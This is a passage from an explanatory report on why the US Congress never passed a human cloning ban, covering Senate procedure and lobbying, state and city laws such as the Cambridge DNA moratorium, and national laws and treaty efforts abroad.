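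That description overstated the 1998 text. Feinstein's bill forbade implanting a cloned embryo but did not require anyone to destroy one, and she protested that Bond had mischaracterised it. A laboratory could also freeze an embryo indefinitely, as The New Atlantis acknowledges. Later partial bans came closer to the description. Hatch's 2003 bill, S. 303, forbade keeping a cloned embryo for more than 14 days, not counting time in the freezer. In 2001, Representative Brian Kerns of Indiana tried to avoid the problem with a bill that forbade cloning only when the scientist intended to implant the embryo. It did not say what should happen to other cloned embryos, but it would have allowed scientists to create them, which most supporters of a total ban also refused to accept.

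People who wanted to exempt research cloning from a ban hoped it would let doctors grow tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject. The Juvenile Diabetes Foundation told Thurmond that this work might yield insulin-producing cells for transplant. Raymond White, who directed a cancer institute in Utah, told Hatch that nuclear transfer might let doctors reprogram the cells of a patient with Parkinson's disease instead of using tissue from fetuses. That argument could appeal to opponents of abortion such as Hatch. In 1998 he still treated the status of cloned embryos as an open question, but by June 2002 he was backing a bill that permitted research cloning.

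Supporters of research cloning also preferred no law to the rival bill. A total ban would have ended research that was legal in all but a few states. They thought it would add little protection against cloned babies, because a partial ban would also cover those and no reputable scientist wanted to make one. *Case Overview, Human Cloning*, a background paper from a university study of lobbying, concluded that supporters of research cloning were "more content with the status quo" than their opponents, and attributed this to President George W. Bush's promise to veto any bill that permitted cloning of any type.

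### The House passes a total ban

Two teams of scientists announced in December 2000 and January 2001 that they would try to clone people, and members of Congress again introduced bills to ban cloning. Representative Dave Weldon of Florida, a physician, sponsored H.R. 2505, which would have banned creating cloned embryos for any purpose, as well as shipping or importing them or any product derived from them. Critics said the import rule would deny Americans treatments developed abroad. The penalties, based on the Congressional Research Service's description of a nearly identical later bill, were up to ten years in prison and a civil penalty of at least $1 million.

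James Greenwood of Pennsylvania, also a Republican, offered a substitute taken from another bill, H.R. 2172. It would have banned cloning with the intent to start a pregnancy, but only for ten years. Researchers who used nuclear transfer would have had to register with the Department of Health and Human Services. The substitute was close to what Clinton's commission had recommended, though its ban would have taken longer to expire.

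On 31 July 2001 the House rejected the substitute by 178 votes to 249, as Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* records. The American Society for Cell Biology's *House Votes to Criminalize* lists 25 Republicans for it and 53 Democrats against. The House then passed H.R. 2505 by 265 to 162, with 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents in favour. Before the vote, members on all sides accepted an amendment by Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, that required a study, within four years, of whether the ban was still needed. Unlike a sunset clause, the study would not have ended the ban, whatever it found.

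The 63 House Democrats who voted for the bill came mostly from conservative or blue-collar districts, but the Center for Genetics and Society counted 12 liberals among them, eight of whom had perfect records of supporting abortion rights. Bush supported the bill. The Senate placed it on its calendar but never took it up.

### The rider of December 2001

On 25 November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, announced that it had created cloned human embryos. None had grown beyond six cells, but the news gave Senate Republicans a reason to act at once. Lott, by then minority leader, attached a rider (a provision added to an unrelated bill in the hope that it will pass with that bill) to a bill on railroad workers' pensions. The rider combined a six-month moratorium on all human cloning with energy measures that included oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge.

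A moratorium might have divided the other side, since its supporters presented it as a vote to "slow down", in the words of one speech in the Congressional Record, while the Senate studied the question. Combining it with oil drilling ruined that chance. Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania, a supporter, admitted that the combination was "driving away opponents of each issue", according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. Rail unions also wanted the rider off the bill because they expected it to block the pensions.

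On 3 December, the vote to end debate on the rider failed by 1 to 94, but the count is a poor measure of senators' views on cloning. Days earlier, according to the Congressional Record (2001), one supporter of the moratorium had urged colleagues to vote against ending debate because the senator wanted a direct vote on the substance. BioCentury's *Senate cloning vote deferred* (2001) reported that the Republicans gave up after they saw they could not reach 60 votes and the majority leader, Tom Daschle of South Dakota, had promised a vote on cloning early in 2002.

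### Lobbying the undecided

Both sides spent the next months lobbying the senators in the middle. On the research side, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research brought together about 70 companies, universities and patient groups. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) described the actor Kevin Kline at a Senate hearing, a petition signed by about 40 Nobel laureates, and former senators working for the cause. Connie Mack, a former senator who sat on the boards of two biotechnology companies, was a senior adviser at a lobbying firm. The Christopher Reeve Paralysis Foundation enlisted Dale Bumpers, a former Democratic senator from Arkansas. Mack and Bumpers had both voted against cloture in 1998.

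The opponents of cloning were an unusual alliance of anti-abortion and left-wing groups. Anti-abortion groups such as the National Right to Life Committee led it at first, then kept a lower profile so that allies on the left could approach liberal senators. Those allies included the Center for Genetics and Society and the International Center for Technology Assessment, which supported abortion rights but feared that rich parents would use cloning technology to alter their children's genes. Some feminists objected that researchers would exploit the women who supplied the eggs. A third group, led by the conservative editor William Kristol, spent more than $100,000 on television advertisements, some of it in North Dakota and Georgia. The left-wing groups wanted a moratorium, while the anti-abortion groups wanted a permanent ban.

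Supporters of cloning research seem to have had more money than opponents. According to National Journal's *Lobbyists Line Up Over Cloning* (2001), the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, spent $1.63 million on lobbying in the first half of 2001, against $418,000 for National Right to Life. The trade group's figure also covers patents, taxes and drug approval, so its spending on cloning alone is unknown. National Right to Life devoted up to a third of its policy budget to cloning and stem cells. Carl Feldbaum, the trade group's president, thought patient groups had more influence than companies.

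### Sixty votes and the last place on the ballot

By June 2002 the two Senate bills were S. 1899, a total ban sponsored by Brownback and the Louisiana Democrat Mary Landrieu, and S. 2439, a partial ban sponsored by Kennedy and Feinstein. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* summarised press reports that the Senate was roughly evenly split, with about 12 senators undecided. That leaves roughly 44 firm votes for each bill.

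Neither side could reach 60 votes by winning over undecided senators alone. All 12 would have brought either side to only 56, so it would have needed at least four more votes from senators who had already chosen the other bill. Seven of the undecided would have been enough for a simple majority of 51. The House decides by simple majority, which is one reason it could pass a ban and the Senate could not.

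In 2002, a total ban on human cloning had already passed the House, and Bush would have signed it. The House had rejected a partial ban, which would have allowed cloning for research, by 71 votes, and Bush had promised to veto one. Overriding a veto would have taken 67 senators and 290 representatives. Supporters of research cloning therefore had almost no chance of enacting their own bill, but they needed only 41 senators to block the total ban.

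The Senate's leaders nevertheless tried to arrange votes on both bills, but quarrelled about the order. Daschle, who supported research cloning, wanted to vote on Brownback's total ban first and Kennedy's partial ban last. Brownback objected that if the total ban failed, some of its supporters would vote for the partial ban to pass some restriction. His fear makes sense only if the members of each bloc were less firm than their leaders. Each bloc had two kinds of supporter, who ranked the possible results differently.

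| Senators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporters of a total ban | Total ban | No law | Partial ban |
| Flexible supporters of a total ban | Total ban | Partial ban | No law |
| Firm supporters of a partial ban | Partial ban | No law | Total ban |
| Flexible supporters of a partial ban | Partial ban | Total ban | No law |

Suppose, for illustration, that each bloc of 44 contained ten flexible senators, who would accept the other bloc's ban if the alternative were no law, and that the 12 undecided senators would vote for any ban. If the total ban came up first, it would get 44 plus 12 votes, or 56, which is short of the 60 needed. The flexible supporters of the partial ban would vote no and wait for their own bill. The partial ban would then get 66 votes, because the ten flexible supporters of the total ban would have no other way to pass something.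 If the order were reversed, the total ban would get the 66, so with these numbers the last bill passes. If fewer than four senators in each bloc were flexible, both bills would fail in either order.

Daschle defended the plan by saying that the final vote should be on "the proposal that the majority supports". Brownback called it "clearly stacked", and offered to accept it if senators could propose amendments to the Kennedy bill. Daschle refused, and said that the obligation to give cloning a fair hearing had been met. Lott agreed, and said that the Senate had more pressing business.

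Both sides had looked for a compromise. Brownback and Landrieu tested support for replacing the permanent ban with a moratorium, which would have lasted two years according to BioWorld (2002). On the other side, Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and Tom Harkin of Iowa considered tighter controls on research. Neither proposal gained enough support. The President's Council on Bioethics backed a moratorium on research cloning a month later, but only because two members changed their votes. In June, nine of the 17 voting members had favoured letting regulated research proceed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two had no ethical objection to the research but wanted more time for discussion.

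After the talks failed, Brownback tried a smaller measure, a rider to a terrorism insurance bill. It would have barred patents on human organisms at any stage of development and on the process of cloning them. Brownback stressed in the Congressional Record (2002) that it was neither a ban nor a moratorium. As Daschle had warned, the rider fell when the Senate voted 65 to 31 for cloture on 18 June, because it was unrelated to the bill. Congress later adopted a similar rule through its spending laws, which since 2004 have forbidden the patent office to use its money to issue patents on human organisms.

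### Bills after 2002

On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned baby. It never produced proof. Several members introduced bills soon after Congress met in January, and on 27 February 2003 the House passed Weldon's ban again, as H.R. 534, by 241 to 155. Fewer members voted than in 2001, but the share in favour was almost the same, at 61 percent compared with 62 percent.

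Greenwood's substitute lost again, 174 to 231. *Cloning*, the National Institutes of Health's legislative summary, gives that vote as 164 to 237, but the roll calls listed by Human Life Action show that this was the count on a separate motion to send the bill back to committee. In the Senate, Brownback introduced a companion to the Weldon bill, and Hatch introduced a partial ban. Senate committees held three hearings that winter and spring, including one on the risks to women who supply eggs, but neither bill reached a vote.

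In 2005 and 2006 members of both chambers reintroduced total and partial bans, along with bills to cut off federal money. The next edition of *Cloning* records no action on any of them after their referral to committee. In 2007, with Democrats in control of the House, Diana DeGette of Colorado obtained a vote on a partial ban, which lost by 204 to 213. In 2009 Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat who opposed abortion, introduced a total ban with 60 Republican cosponsors and two Democratic ones. The last bill in The New Atlantis's 2015 survey is a total ban from 2013 by Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican. Neither Stupak's bill nor Harris's led to a law.

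### Procedure, abortion, lobbying and urgency

The 60-vote rule mattered most in 2002, when a majority of the Senate might have passed a total ban that the House and the president already supported. It does not explain the failure in 1998, when the total ban also fell short of a majority. Daschle's control of the calendar explains less, because no cloning ban reached the floor from 2003 to 2006, when Republicans ran the Senate under Frist, who had sponsored the 1998 bill.

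Senate procedure could also help pass a ban that both sides wanted. In July 2006 Frist arranged votes on three bills under an agreement that allowed no amendments. One of them, the Fetus Farming Prohibition Act, outlawed acquiring tissue from a pregnancy started to provide it, or from a human embryo or fetus implanted in an animal. It passed 100 to 0 and became law the next day. A ban on reproductive cloning alone might have passed as easily, but supporters of a total ban had a reason to resist one. The ban on cloned babies was the popular half of their bill, and if Congress had passed it separately, a ban on research cloning would have had to pass without it.

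Abortion politics accounts for most of the division between the blocs. The Center for Genetics and Society found that all 42 votes for cloture in 1998 came from senators who opposed abortion, and that the 2001 House vote followed the same line with few exceptions. Hatch and Mack opposed abortion but defended research cloning, while Landrieu and the liberal House Democrats supported abortion rights but opposed research cloning. Each side needed such exceptions to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and neither had enough of them.

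Opponents of cloning often blamed the biotechnology industry, and the Center for Public Integrity's investigation *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* (2001) concluded that campaign contributions and lobbying had helped to prevent any law. The industry's conduct in 1998 fits that account. It officially favoured the partial ban but, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, did nothing to help pass it once the total ban had failed. Yet the industry lobbied heavily in 2001 and could not stop the House from passing a total ban. Its influence was probably greatest in the Senate, where it only had to help keep 41 senators opposed to a total ban, many of whom had relatives or constituents with diseases that cloning research might help treat.

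The case for a compromise was weaker from the start because a ban did not seem urgent. Kennedy told the Senate in February 1998 that there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow", since no reputable scientist wanted to clone a person and none yet could. Durbin of Illinois added that Seed had no laboratory and had recently lost a house to foreclosure. The Food and Drug Administration also claimed that it could already forbid cloning attempts, which gave senators another reason to wait.

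The main votes followed alarming announcements about cloning. The Senate voted five weeks after Seed's, the rider came days after Advanced Cell Technology's, and the House passed its second ban two months after Clonaid's. None of these announcements led to a confirmed clone. In 2005 the field's most celebrated result, a South Korean team's report of stem cells from cloned human embryos, turned out to be fabricated. By then the Senate had moved on to arguing about federal money for stem cells from embryos left over at fertility clinics. Fading urgency helps explain why the bills got so little attention after 2003. It cannot explain the failures of 1998 and 2002, when the announcements were recent and senators who said they wanted a ban still voted against the one before them.

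## The bans that states and cities did pass

While Congress deadlocked, state legislatures and voters passed their own cloning bans. According to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*, as of 2015 seven states banned both reproductive and research cloning: Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Another ten banned only reproductive cloning: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey and Rhode Island. More than half the states had no cloning law.

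The count for 2026 is slightly different. Indiana's criminal code, in *Unlawful participation in human cloning; exception*, makes it a felony for anyone to take part in cloning, to implant a cloned embryo, or to ship or receive one. The survey listed the state as having no direct ban because its 2005 law deals mainly with hospitals and state colleges. Rhode Island's ban expired on 7 July 2017 under the *Sunset clause* (1998) in the Rhode Island General Laws, and the legislature has not renewed it. That makes eight states with a total ban and nine with a partial one, provided the others have not changed their statutes since 2015.

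Three states put sunset clauses in their bans. California replaced its temporary ban with a permanent one before it ran out. Louisiana's 1999 ban lapsed in 2003. Rhode Island renewed its 1998 ban in 2002, let it lapse in 2010, passed it again in 2013 and let it lapse again in 2017. Nothing suggests that legislators in Louisiana or Rhode Island had decided that cloning babies was now acceptable. The National Research Council panel had worried that a ban could disappear because nobody acted, and this happened in both states.

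### California, Michigan, New Jersey and Missouri

| State | Date of ban | What it forbids | Research cloning | Maximum penalty for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1997, permanent since 2002 | Nuclear transfer in order to start a pregnancy | Legal | Civil penalty of $250,000, or more if the violator profited |
| Michigan | 1998 | Nuclear transfer to produce a human embryo | Banned | 10 years and a $10 million fine, plus a $10 million civil penalty |
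| New Jersey | 2004 | Growing a cell through to the "newborn" stage | Legal | First-degree crime, ordinarily 10 to 20 years |
| Missouri | 2006 | Implanting anything but a fertilised human egg in a uterus | Legal | 15 years and a $250,000 fine |

California's first ban on human cloning, passed in 1997 after the Dolly announcement that year, was due to expire on 1 January 2003. A 2002 law removed the expiry date and extended the ban to nuclear transfer into animal eggs. It also let the state health department refine the definition of reproductive cloning by regulation. Under *Section 24187* of the California Health and Safety Code (1997), the state health director imposes penalties after a hearing, up to $1 million for a clinic or company, with a higher limit for anyone who makes money from the violation. In 2004 voters amended the state constitution to include a right to derive stem cells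 by nuclear transfer.

Michigan imposes prison and much larger fines. Its *Public Health Code* (Michigan Legislature, 1998) defines human cloning as using nuclear transfer "to produce a human embryo", so creating the embryo in a laboratory is already an offence. *The Michigan Penal Code* (Michigan Legislature, 1998) sets the criminal penalty. Oklahoma forbids much the same conduct, but only as a misdemeanour.

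A defendant charged under Michigan's ban could argue that it doesn't cover cloned human embryos. The health code defines an embryo as an egg with a full set of genes that is "capable of differentiating and maturing into a complete human being", and nobody has shown that a cloned human embryo can do that. The prosecutor's best answer would be that the state also punishes attempts. In 2006 a Republican senator, Shirley Johnson, proposed raising the maximum sentence to 15 years, but MichiganVotes' *2006 Senate Bill 1347* (2006) shows that her bill could take effect only if the state also repealed its ban on embryonic stem cell research. The maximum is still ten years. Voters loosened the rules on stem cell research in 2008 but left the cloning ban in place.

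New Jersey's law mainly permits research. *Senate, No. 1909* (New Jersey Legislature, 2002) declared that stem cell research, including nuclear transfer, "shall be permitted" if an institutional review board reviews each project. A short section at the end made it a crime to clone a human being, defined as replicating a person by cultivating a cell "through the egg, embryo, fetal and newborn stages". The Center for Bioethics and Culture, which opposed the law, objected in *Cloning Legal in New Jersey* (2006) that this did not forbid placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Read literally, the law would let a scientist start a cloned pregnancy, end it before birth and study the fetus.

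The gap was probably an accident. The same definition appears in *Assembly, No. 2849* (New Jersey Legislature, 1997), a bill on genetic information introduced a month after the news of Dolly's cloning, before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. The sponsors of the later law seem to have reused its wording without considering how it would work alongside a right to do research. A prosecutor could still argue that anyone who implants a cloned embryo "engages" in cloning. The federal Fetus Farming Prohibition Act has barred such use of a fetus since 2006.

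Supporters of research cloning proposed Missouri's ban. Anti-abortion legislators in the state had tried and failed to outlaw nuclear transfer, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell initiative cleared for petition gathering* describes the ballot drive as a reaction to those attempts. The first limit in *Constitutional Amendment 2* (Missouri Secretary of State, 2006) is "No person may clone or attempt to clone a human being". The amendment defines cloning as implantation, so it does not ban making a cloned embryo in a laboratory. Most of the rest limits what the government can do. State and local bodies may not "prevent, restrict, obstruct, or discourage" stem cell research that the amendment permits, or punish an institution for such research by withholding money meant for other purposes.

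The amendment won by 1,085,396 votes to 1,034,596, or 51.2 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Stem Cell Research Act, Amendment 2 (2006)*. A single question covered both the ban on cloned babies and the protection of research, so the result does not show how many voters wanted each. Campaign funding was also uneven. James and Virginia Stowers, cancer survivors who had founded a medical research institute in Kansas City, had given nearly 97 percent of the supporters' $25.5 million by October, as Wolken (2006) reported in *One couple dominates stem cell donations*. Opponents circulated a repeal petition for 2008, but the section is still in the constitution.

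### Why a state could pass a ban

A narrow majority was usually enough to pass a state measure. Missouri's amendment passed with 51.2 percent, which would have fallen well short under the US Senate's 60-vote rule. In New Jersey, the state Senate approved the research bill unanimously, but opponents stalled it in the Assembly for most of 2003, until supporters found the 41 votes they needed (American Medical News, 2004). Most state senates have no equivalent of the 60-vote rule. Maryland's does allow filibusters, and Slevin's *Stem cell debate reaches beyond Washington* described how the threat of one killed a bill to spend $23 million a year on stem cell research. Maryland passed a later version in 2006 that included a ban on reproductive cloning.

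Total bans were easier to pass when one party held control. Indiana's bill passed by 80 votes to 15, according to Masson's Blog. When the parties shared power, one could block the other. Minnesota's legislature passed a total ban in 2011, but Governor Mark Dayton, a Democrat, vetoed it. Bans on cloned babies alone could pass even when the parties shared power. In California, a Democratic legislature passed one in 1997 and a Republican governor, Pete Wilson, signed it.

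The stakes were also lower in a state, since a federal total ban would have ended research cloning nationwide, while Michigan's ended it only in Michigan. Supporters of research could lose there and win in New Jersey, and each side could get a law somewhere without giving up its principle. States could also change their laws more easily than Congress could. Iowa had made both kinds of cloning a felony, with up to ten years in prison, but in 2007 it replaced that statute with one that permits research cloning.

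### The Cambridge moratorium

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried to stop a line of research two decades before Dolly. In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists and residents feared that an altered microbe might escape. On 23 June the city council held a crowded hearing on what Scheffler (2023), in *David Clem*, calls "the unprecedented act of banning a scientific technique". Clem, a councillor, pressed the scientists on why they wanted to do this work in a densely populated city.

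On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*. The moratorium covered only experiments for which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required its two strictest levels of physical containment. The council later extended it by three months.

It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In an August letter, Sullivan (1976) noted that some people wanted the board to consist of supporters and opponents of the research, but the board that met had neither. According to Cambridge Day, its members were seven residents with no experience of biology research, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended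 that the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci still wanted a complete ban, but the council rejected it in February 1977 and adopted the board's proposals. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci voted for the final ordinance. The Cambridge ordinance required laboratories to write a safety manual, train all their staff and submit to a new city Biohazards Committee. In 1981 the council extended the rules to commercial laboratories by 8 to 1 and made companies share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Anyone who uses recombinant DNA in the city today needs a permit under the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), and about 130 biotechnology companies hold one.

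The moratorium could turn into licensing because the council's objection was about safety. Evidence could show whether the work was safe enough and which precautions would help, and the NIH guidelines gave the board rules to start from. The board also had to report by a short deadline. Safety evidence could not have settled the dispute over research cloning, because someone who believes that a cloned embryo is a human life will not accept a permit system for destroying it, however careful the laboratory.

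Many people feared that the rules would drive scientists out. In 1980 word leaked that the biotechnology company Biogen planned a large laboratory in East Cambridge, as McKibben (1980) reported in *The Gene-Splicers Return*. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, Scheffler argues that local regulation calmed the industry and the public, and encouraged firms to cluster near the universities. When the city accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws in the late 1970s, Biogen's officials reminded it to put them back. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies in any case, so the rules were only part of the reason they came. But the rules did not keep the industry away, although some firms did at first look for places with fewer rules, mostly in California.

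### Moving to another state

A state's ban applies only within its borders, and federal limits on funding embryo research made state money especially attractive. California's voters committed $3 billion to stem cell research over ten years, and New York had spent more than $300 million by 2015, according to The New Atlantis. BioWorld described New Jersey's law as a move to bring in research dollars, although the state's voters refused in 2007 to borrow $450 million for the purpose. Arizona, Indiana, Louisiana, Michigan and Nebraska instead barred public money for cloning research.

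Missouri lost investment even though its constitution protected stem cell research. In June 2007 the Stowers Institute suspended a $300 million expansion. St. Louis Public Radio's *Stowers Institute halts expansion plans, but buys more land* (2007) reported that the institute had moved about $850 million of its endowment to a new Delaware corporation. Legislators had stripped money from research projects, and some wanted to repeal the constitutional amendment. The institute still bought 100 acres in Kansas City in case the politics changed. Kevin Eggan, a Harvard scientist who had considered moving to Missouri, told the Lawrence Journal-World, in *Stem cell movement in Missouri suffers setbacks*, that he could not go where his research "could become illegal". One institute and one scientist are thin evidence, but they suggest that the prospect of a ban can drive researchers away almost as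 effectively as a ban.

There is less evidence that scientists left the states that banned research cloning. In 2013 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon, which has no cloning law, became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos. The team had not moved there to escape bans in Michigan or Virginia, but its success shows how little a ban in some states can do to stop the work nationally. California's rules on eggs had more effect on who could use the results. Mitalipov's laboratory had paid women up to $5,000 to provide eggs. California does not allow such payments for research, so the state's publicly funded laboratories could not use the Oregon cell lines.

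Reproductive cloning would be even easier to move to another state. A patient could have the embryo implanted in a state with no cloning law and come home pregnant. Arkansas, Indiana and Oklahoma forbid shipping or receiving cloned embryos, but those bans do not obviously cover a pregnant woman, and few legislators would want them to. Only the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over cloning attempts covers the whole country.

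No state appears to have prosecuted anyone under a cloning law. The New Atlantis's survey of all 50 states mentions no case, and no scientist has produced a confirmed cloned baby. States with total bans could have prosecuted laboratory work alone, but the best-known American experiments took place elsewhere. Advanced Cell Technology announced its cloned embryos in Massachusetts in 2001, four years before that state passed a cloning law, and Mitalipov worked in Oregon. Courts have therefore probably never tested Michigan's definition of an embryo or New Jersey's "newborn" wording.

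## National bans abroad and the attempts at a treaty

Parliaments in other countries passed the bans on human cloning that Congress could not. Their members also disagreed about research cloning, but one side won in each country except Australia, where each side won in turn. Governments then tried to agree on a treaty, but disagreement over research cloning stopped them, as it had stopped the US Senate.

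| Country and year of law | Implanting a cloned embryo | Making one for research | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1990 | Banned | Banned, though the wording leaves some doubt | 5 years or a fine |
| Japan, 2000 | Banned | Subject to advance notice and ministry guidelines | 10 years, 10 million yen, or both |
| Canada, 2004 | Banned | Banned | 10 years, C$500,000, or both |
| Singapore, 2004 | Banned | Legal for up to 14 days of growth | 10 years, S$100,000, or both |
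| Australia, 2002 | Banned | Banned | 15 years |
| Australia, as amended in 2006 | Banned | Legal with a licence, for up to 14 days of growth | 15 years for implanting; 10 for making one without a licence |

### Germany, Japan, Canada and Singapore

In 1990, six years before Dolly was born, Germany's Bundestag passed the *Act for Protection of Embryos*, which punishes anyone who causes a human embryo to develop "with the same genetic information" as another embryo, fetus or person, living or dead. According to *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*, published by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, the act rules out research cloning by nuclear transfer.

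Like Britain's 1990 law, the Act has the weakness of defining an embryo by fertilisation. Under the Act, "embryo" already means the fertilised egg from the moment the nuclei fuse. Lawyers who think the Act covers the method used to clone Dolly rely on the word "already", which suggests that a fertilised egg is only one kind of embryo. A German court would have less freedom than Lord Bingham had to interpret the Act by its purpose, because the German constitution forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy. No prosecution seems to have tested this.

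Japan's parliament made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo and left officials to regulate the laboratory work. Under the *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* (2000), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, anyone who wants to make a cloned embryo must notify the science minister and wait up to 60 days, during which the minister can order changes or stop the plan. Making one without notice carries up to a year in prison. The ministry's first guidelines did not allow cloned human embryos, but in 2009 it changed them to permit some research on disease, without needing a new Act. The criminal ban covers embryos made from body cells and several kinds of human-animal embryo, but not embryos made by splitting, which only the guidelines control.

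Japan's upper house passed the anti-cloning bill by 229 votes to 11, according to CBS News' *Anti-Cloning Law Passed In Japan*. The article also reported that it was the first Japanese law to penalise a specific kind of research.

Canada's *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004) bans human cloning by any technique and for any purpose. It also forbids transplanting a clone into a person, an animal or an "artificial device", which would have met Baroness Knight's objection to the British Act of 2001. It makes offering, advertising or paying for the work an offence. The Supreme Court later struck down other parts of the Act but left this ban in place.

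Singapore was building a biotechnology industry and wanted to keep nuclear transfer legal. The *Human Cloning and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2004* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2004) forbids placing a clone in a human or animal body, or growing one for more than 14 days. The Ministry of Health's *Human Cloning and Other Prohibited Practices Act* (2018) describes the second rule as a safeguard against anyone trying to avoid the first by growing a fetus outside the body. The bill was popular, and Reuters' *Singapore bans cloning* (2004) reported that the government doubled the proposed five-year sentence after public pressure.

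Broader bans do not always carry heavier penalties. Germany restricts embryo research more tightly than Singapore does, but its maximum sentence for cloning is half as long.

### Australia's ban and its review

Australia's government first put its cloning ban in the same bill as rules for research on spare embryos from fertility clinics. The House of Representatives then split the bill. McKeown, Lundie and Woods (2008), in *Conscience Votes in the Federal Parliament since 1996*, record that the cloning half passed the House without a counted vote, while members divided over the other half. Supporters of a ban in the US Congress never got a similar split.

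Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* made it a crime to create a cloned embryo for any purpose. It avoided the gap in Michigan's law by barring the defence that the embryo "could not have survived". Section 25 required an independent review after two years. The reviewers had to consider scientific developments and "community standards", and recommend amendments before the Act's third anniversary. Section 25 did not end the ban if Parliament ignored the report.

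The review, chaired by retired federal judge John Lockhart, reported on 19 December 2005, exactly three years after the Act became law. The Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations* lists 54 proposals. The committee wanted to keep reproductive cloning a crime but to let scientists clone embryos under licence and study them for up to 14 days.

Prime Minister John Howard's cabinet decided to keep the law as it was. Government backbenchers objected, and just over a week after ruling out any change, Howard allowed a conscience vote, in which members need not follow their party. Kay Patterson, a former health minister, introduced a private bill, which passed the Senate by 34 votes to 32. PET's *Australia's House of Representatives approves cloning bill* gives the lower house vote as 82 to 62. Howard and the opposition leader, Kevin Rudd, both voted against the bill, but most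 members of both their parties voted for it.

The review date therefore led to a report that gave supporters of research cloning a proposal to campaign for. But no one had to hold a vote, and the government would probably have let the matter rest if its own members had been content.

The New Atlantis objected that the Lockhart committee had only one scientific advance to justify urgency, a South Korean team's stem cells from cloned embryos, and that investigators confirmed that work was fraudulent ten days after the report came out. It also complained that every member except Lockhart had already taken part in the stem cell debate. A fixed review date makes legislators reconsider the science as it happens to stand that year, and whoever appoints the panel has a good deal of influence over the result.

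Even so, the Australian review clause worked better than a sunset clause would have, because the ban on cloning a baby, which everyone supported, was never at risk of lapsing. If the 2002 Act had expired after three years, Australia would have had no federal ban on cloning a baby for about 18 months, until the amendments took effect in June 2007, unless Parliament had agreed on a renewal first. Parliament also raised the sentences for some other offences, such as growing an embryo outside the body for more than 14 days, from ten years to fifteen.

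A second review followed in 2011. The *Report of the Independent Review* (2011), published by the NHMRC, Australia's medical research council, counted 264 submissions, down from 1,035 in 2005, and none of the 264 supported reproductive cloning. The committee noted a lack of progress in nuclear transfer research, in animals as well as humans, but a majority still recommended that licensed research continue. The same lack of results might have kept the ban in place in 2006, but by 2011 the law already permitted the research, so opponents had to persuade Parliament to change it.

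People who want a total ban have reason to distrust scheduled reviews, since Australia's uncontested ban lost its disputed half after the first one. People concerned only about cloned babies can be reassured that both reviews recommended keeping that offence. The 2011 committee wanted further reviews every five years, but the *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, as amended in 2022, limits future reviews to mitochondrial donation.

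### The Council of Europe protocol

The only binding treaty against human cloning is the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). Nineteen of the human rights organisation's 40 member countries signed it in Paris on 12 January that year, 11 months after the news of Dolly, and it came into force in 2001. It bans creating genetically identical human beings, with no exceptions, and its preamble mentions both embryo splitting and nuclear transfer.

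The drafters reached agreement quickly partly because they left "human being" undefined. The Netherlands declared when it signed that it took the term to mean a person who has been born. Laurance, in The Independent, described the protocol as a total ban on human cloning that allowed the cloning of cells for research.

The protocol supplements a wider convention on biomedicine, which a country must join to join the protocol. Article 18 of the convention, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*, forbids creating human embryos for research. A country that has joined the protocol and treats a clone as an embryo therefore may not create clones for research either.

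About two dozen countries have ratified the protocol, including Spain, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists Denmark's signature on the first day but no ratification. Britain and Germany never signed. Britain licensed the creation of embryos for research, which Article 18 of the convention forbids. German critics thought the convention too weak, especially in protecting patients who cannot consent to research. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia helped draft the convention and could have joined it, but did not.

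The Council of Europe has no inspectors to check laboratories. The protocol mainly makes a ban harder to repeal in the countries that joined, because a parliament would have to withdraw from the treaty before legalising reproductive cloning.

### The United Nations negotiations

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning alone. Every government that had spoken on reproductive cloning was against it. France and Germany argued that a narrow treaty could be ready quickly, and that governments could take up research cloning afterwards. In December the Assembly set up a committee, open to all members, to work on the proposed treaty.

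When the committee met in early 2002, the United States, Spain and the Holy See, which has observer status, asked for a treaty against all human cloning. They made the same arguments against a partial ban that Bond and Brownback had made in the Senate. The two camps could not agree that autumn, and the Assembly postponed the question for a year.

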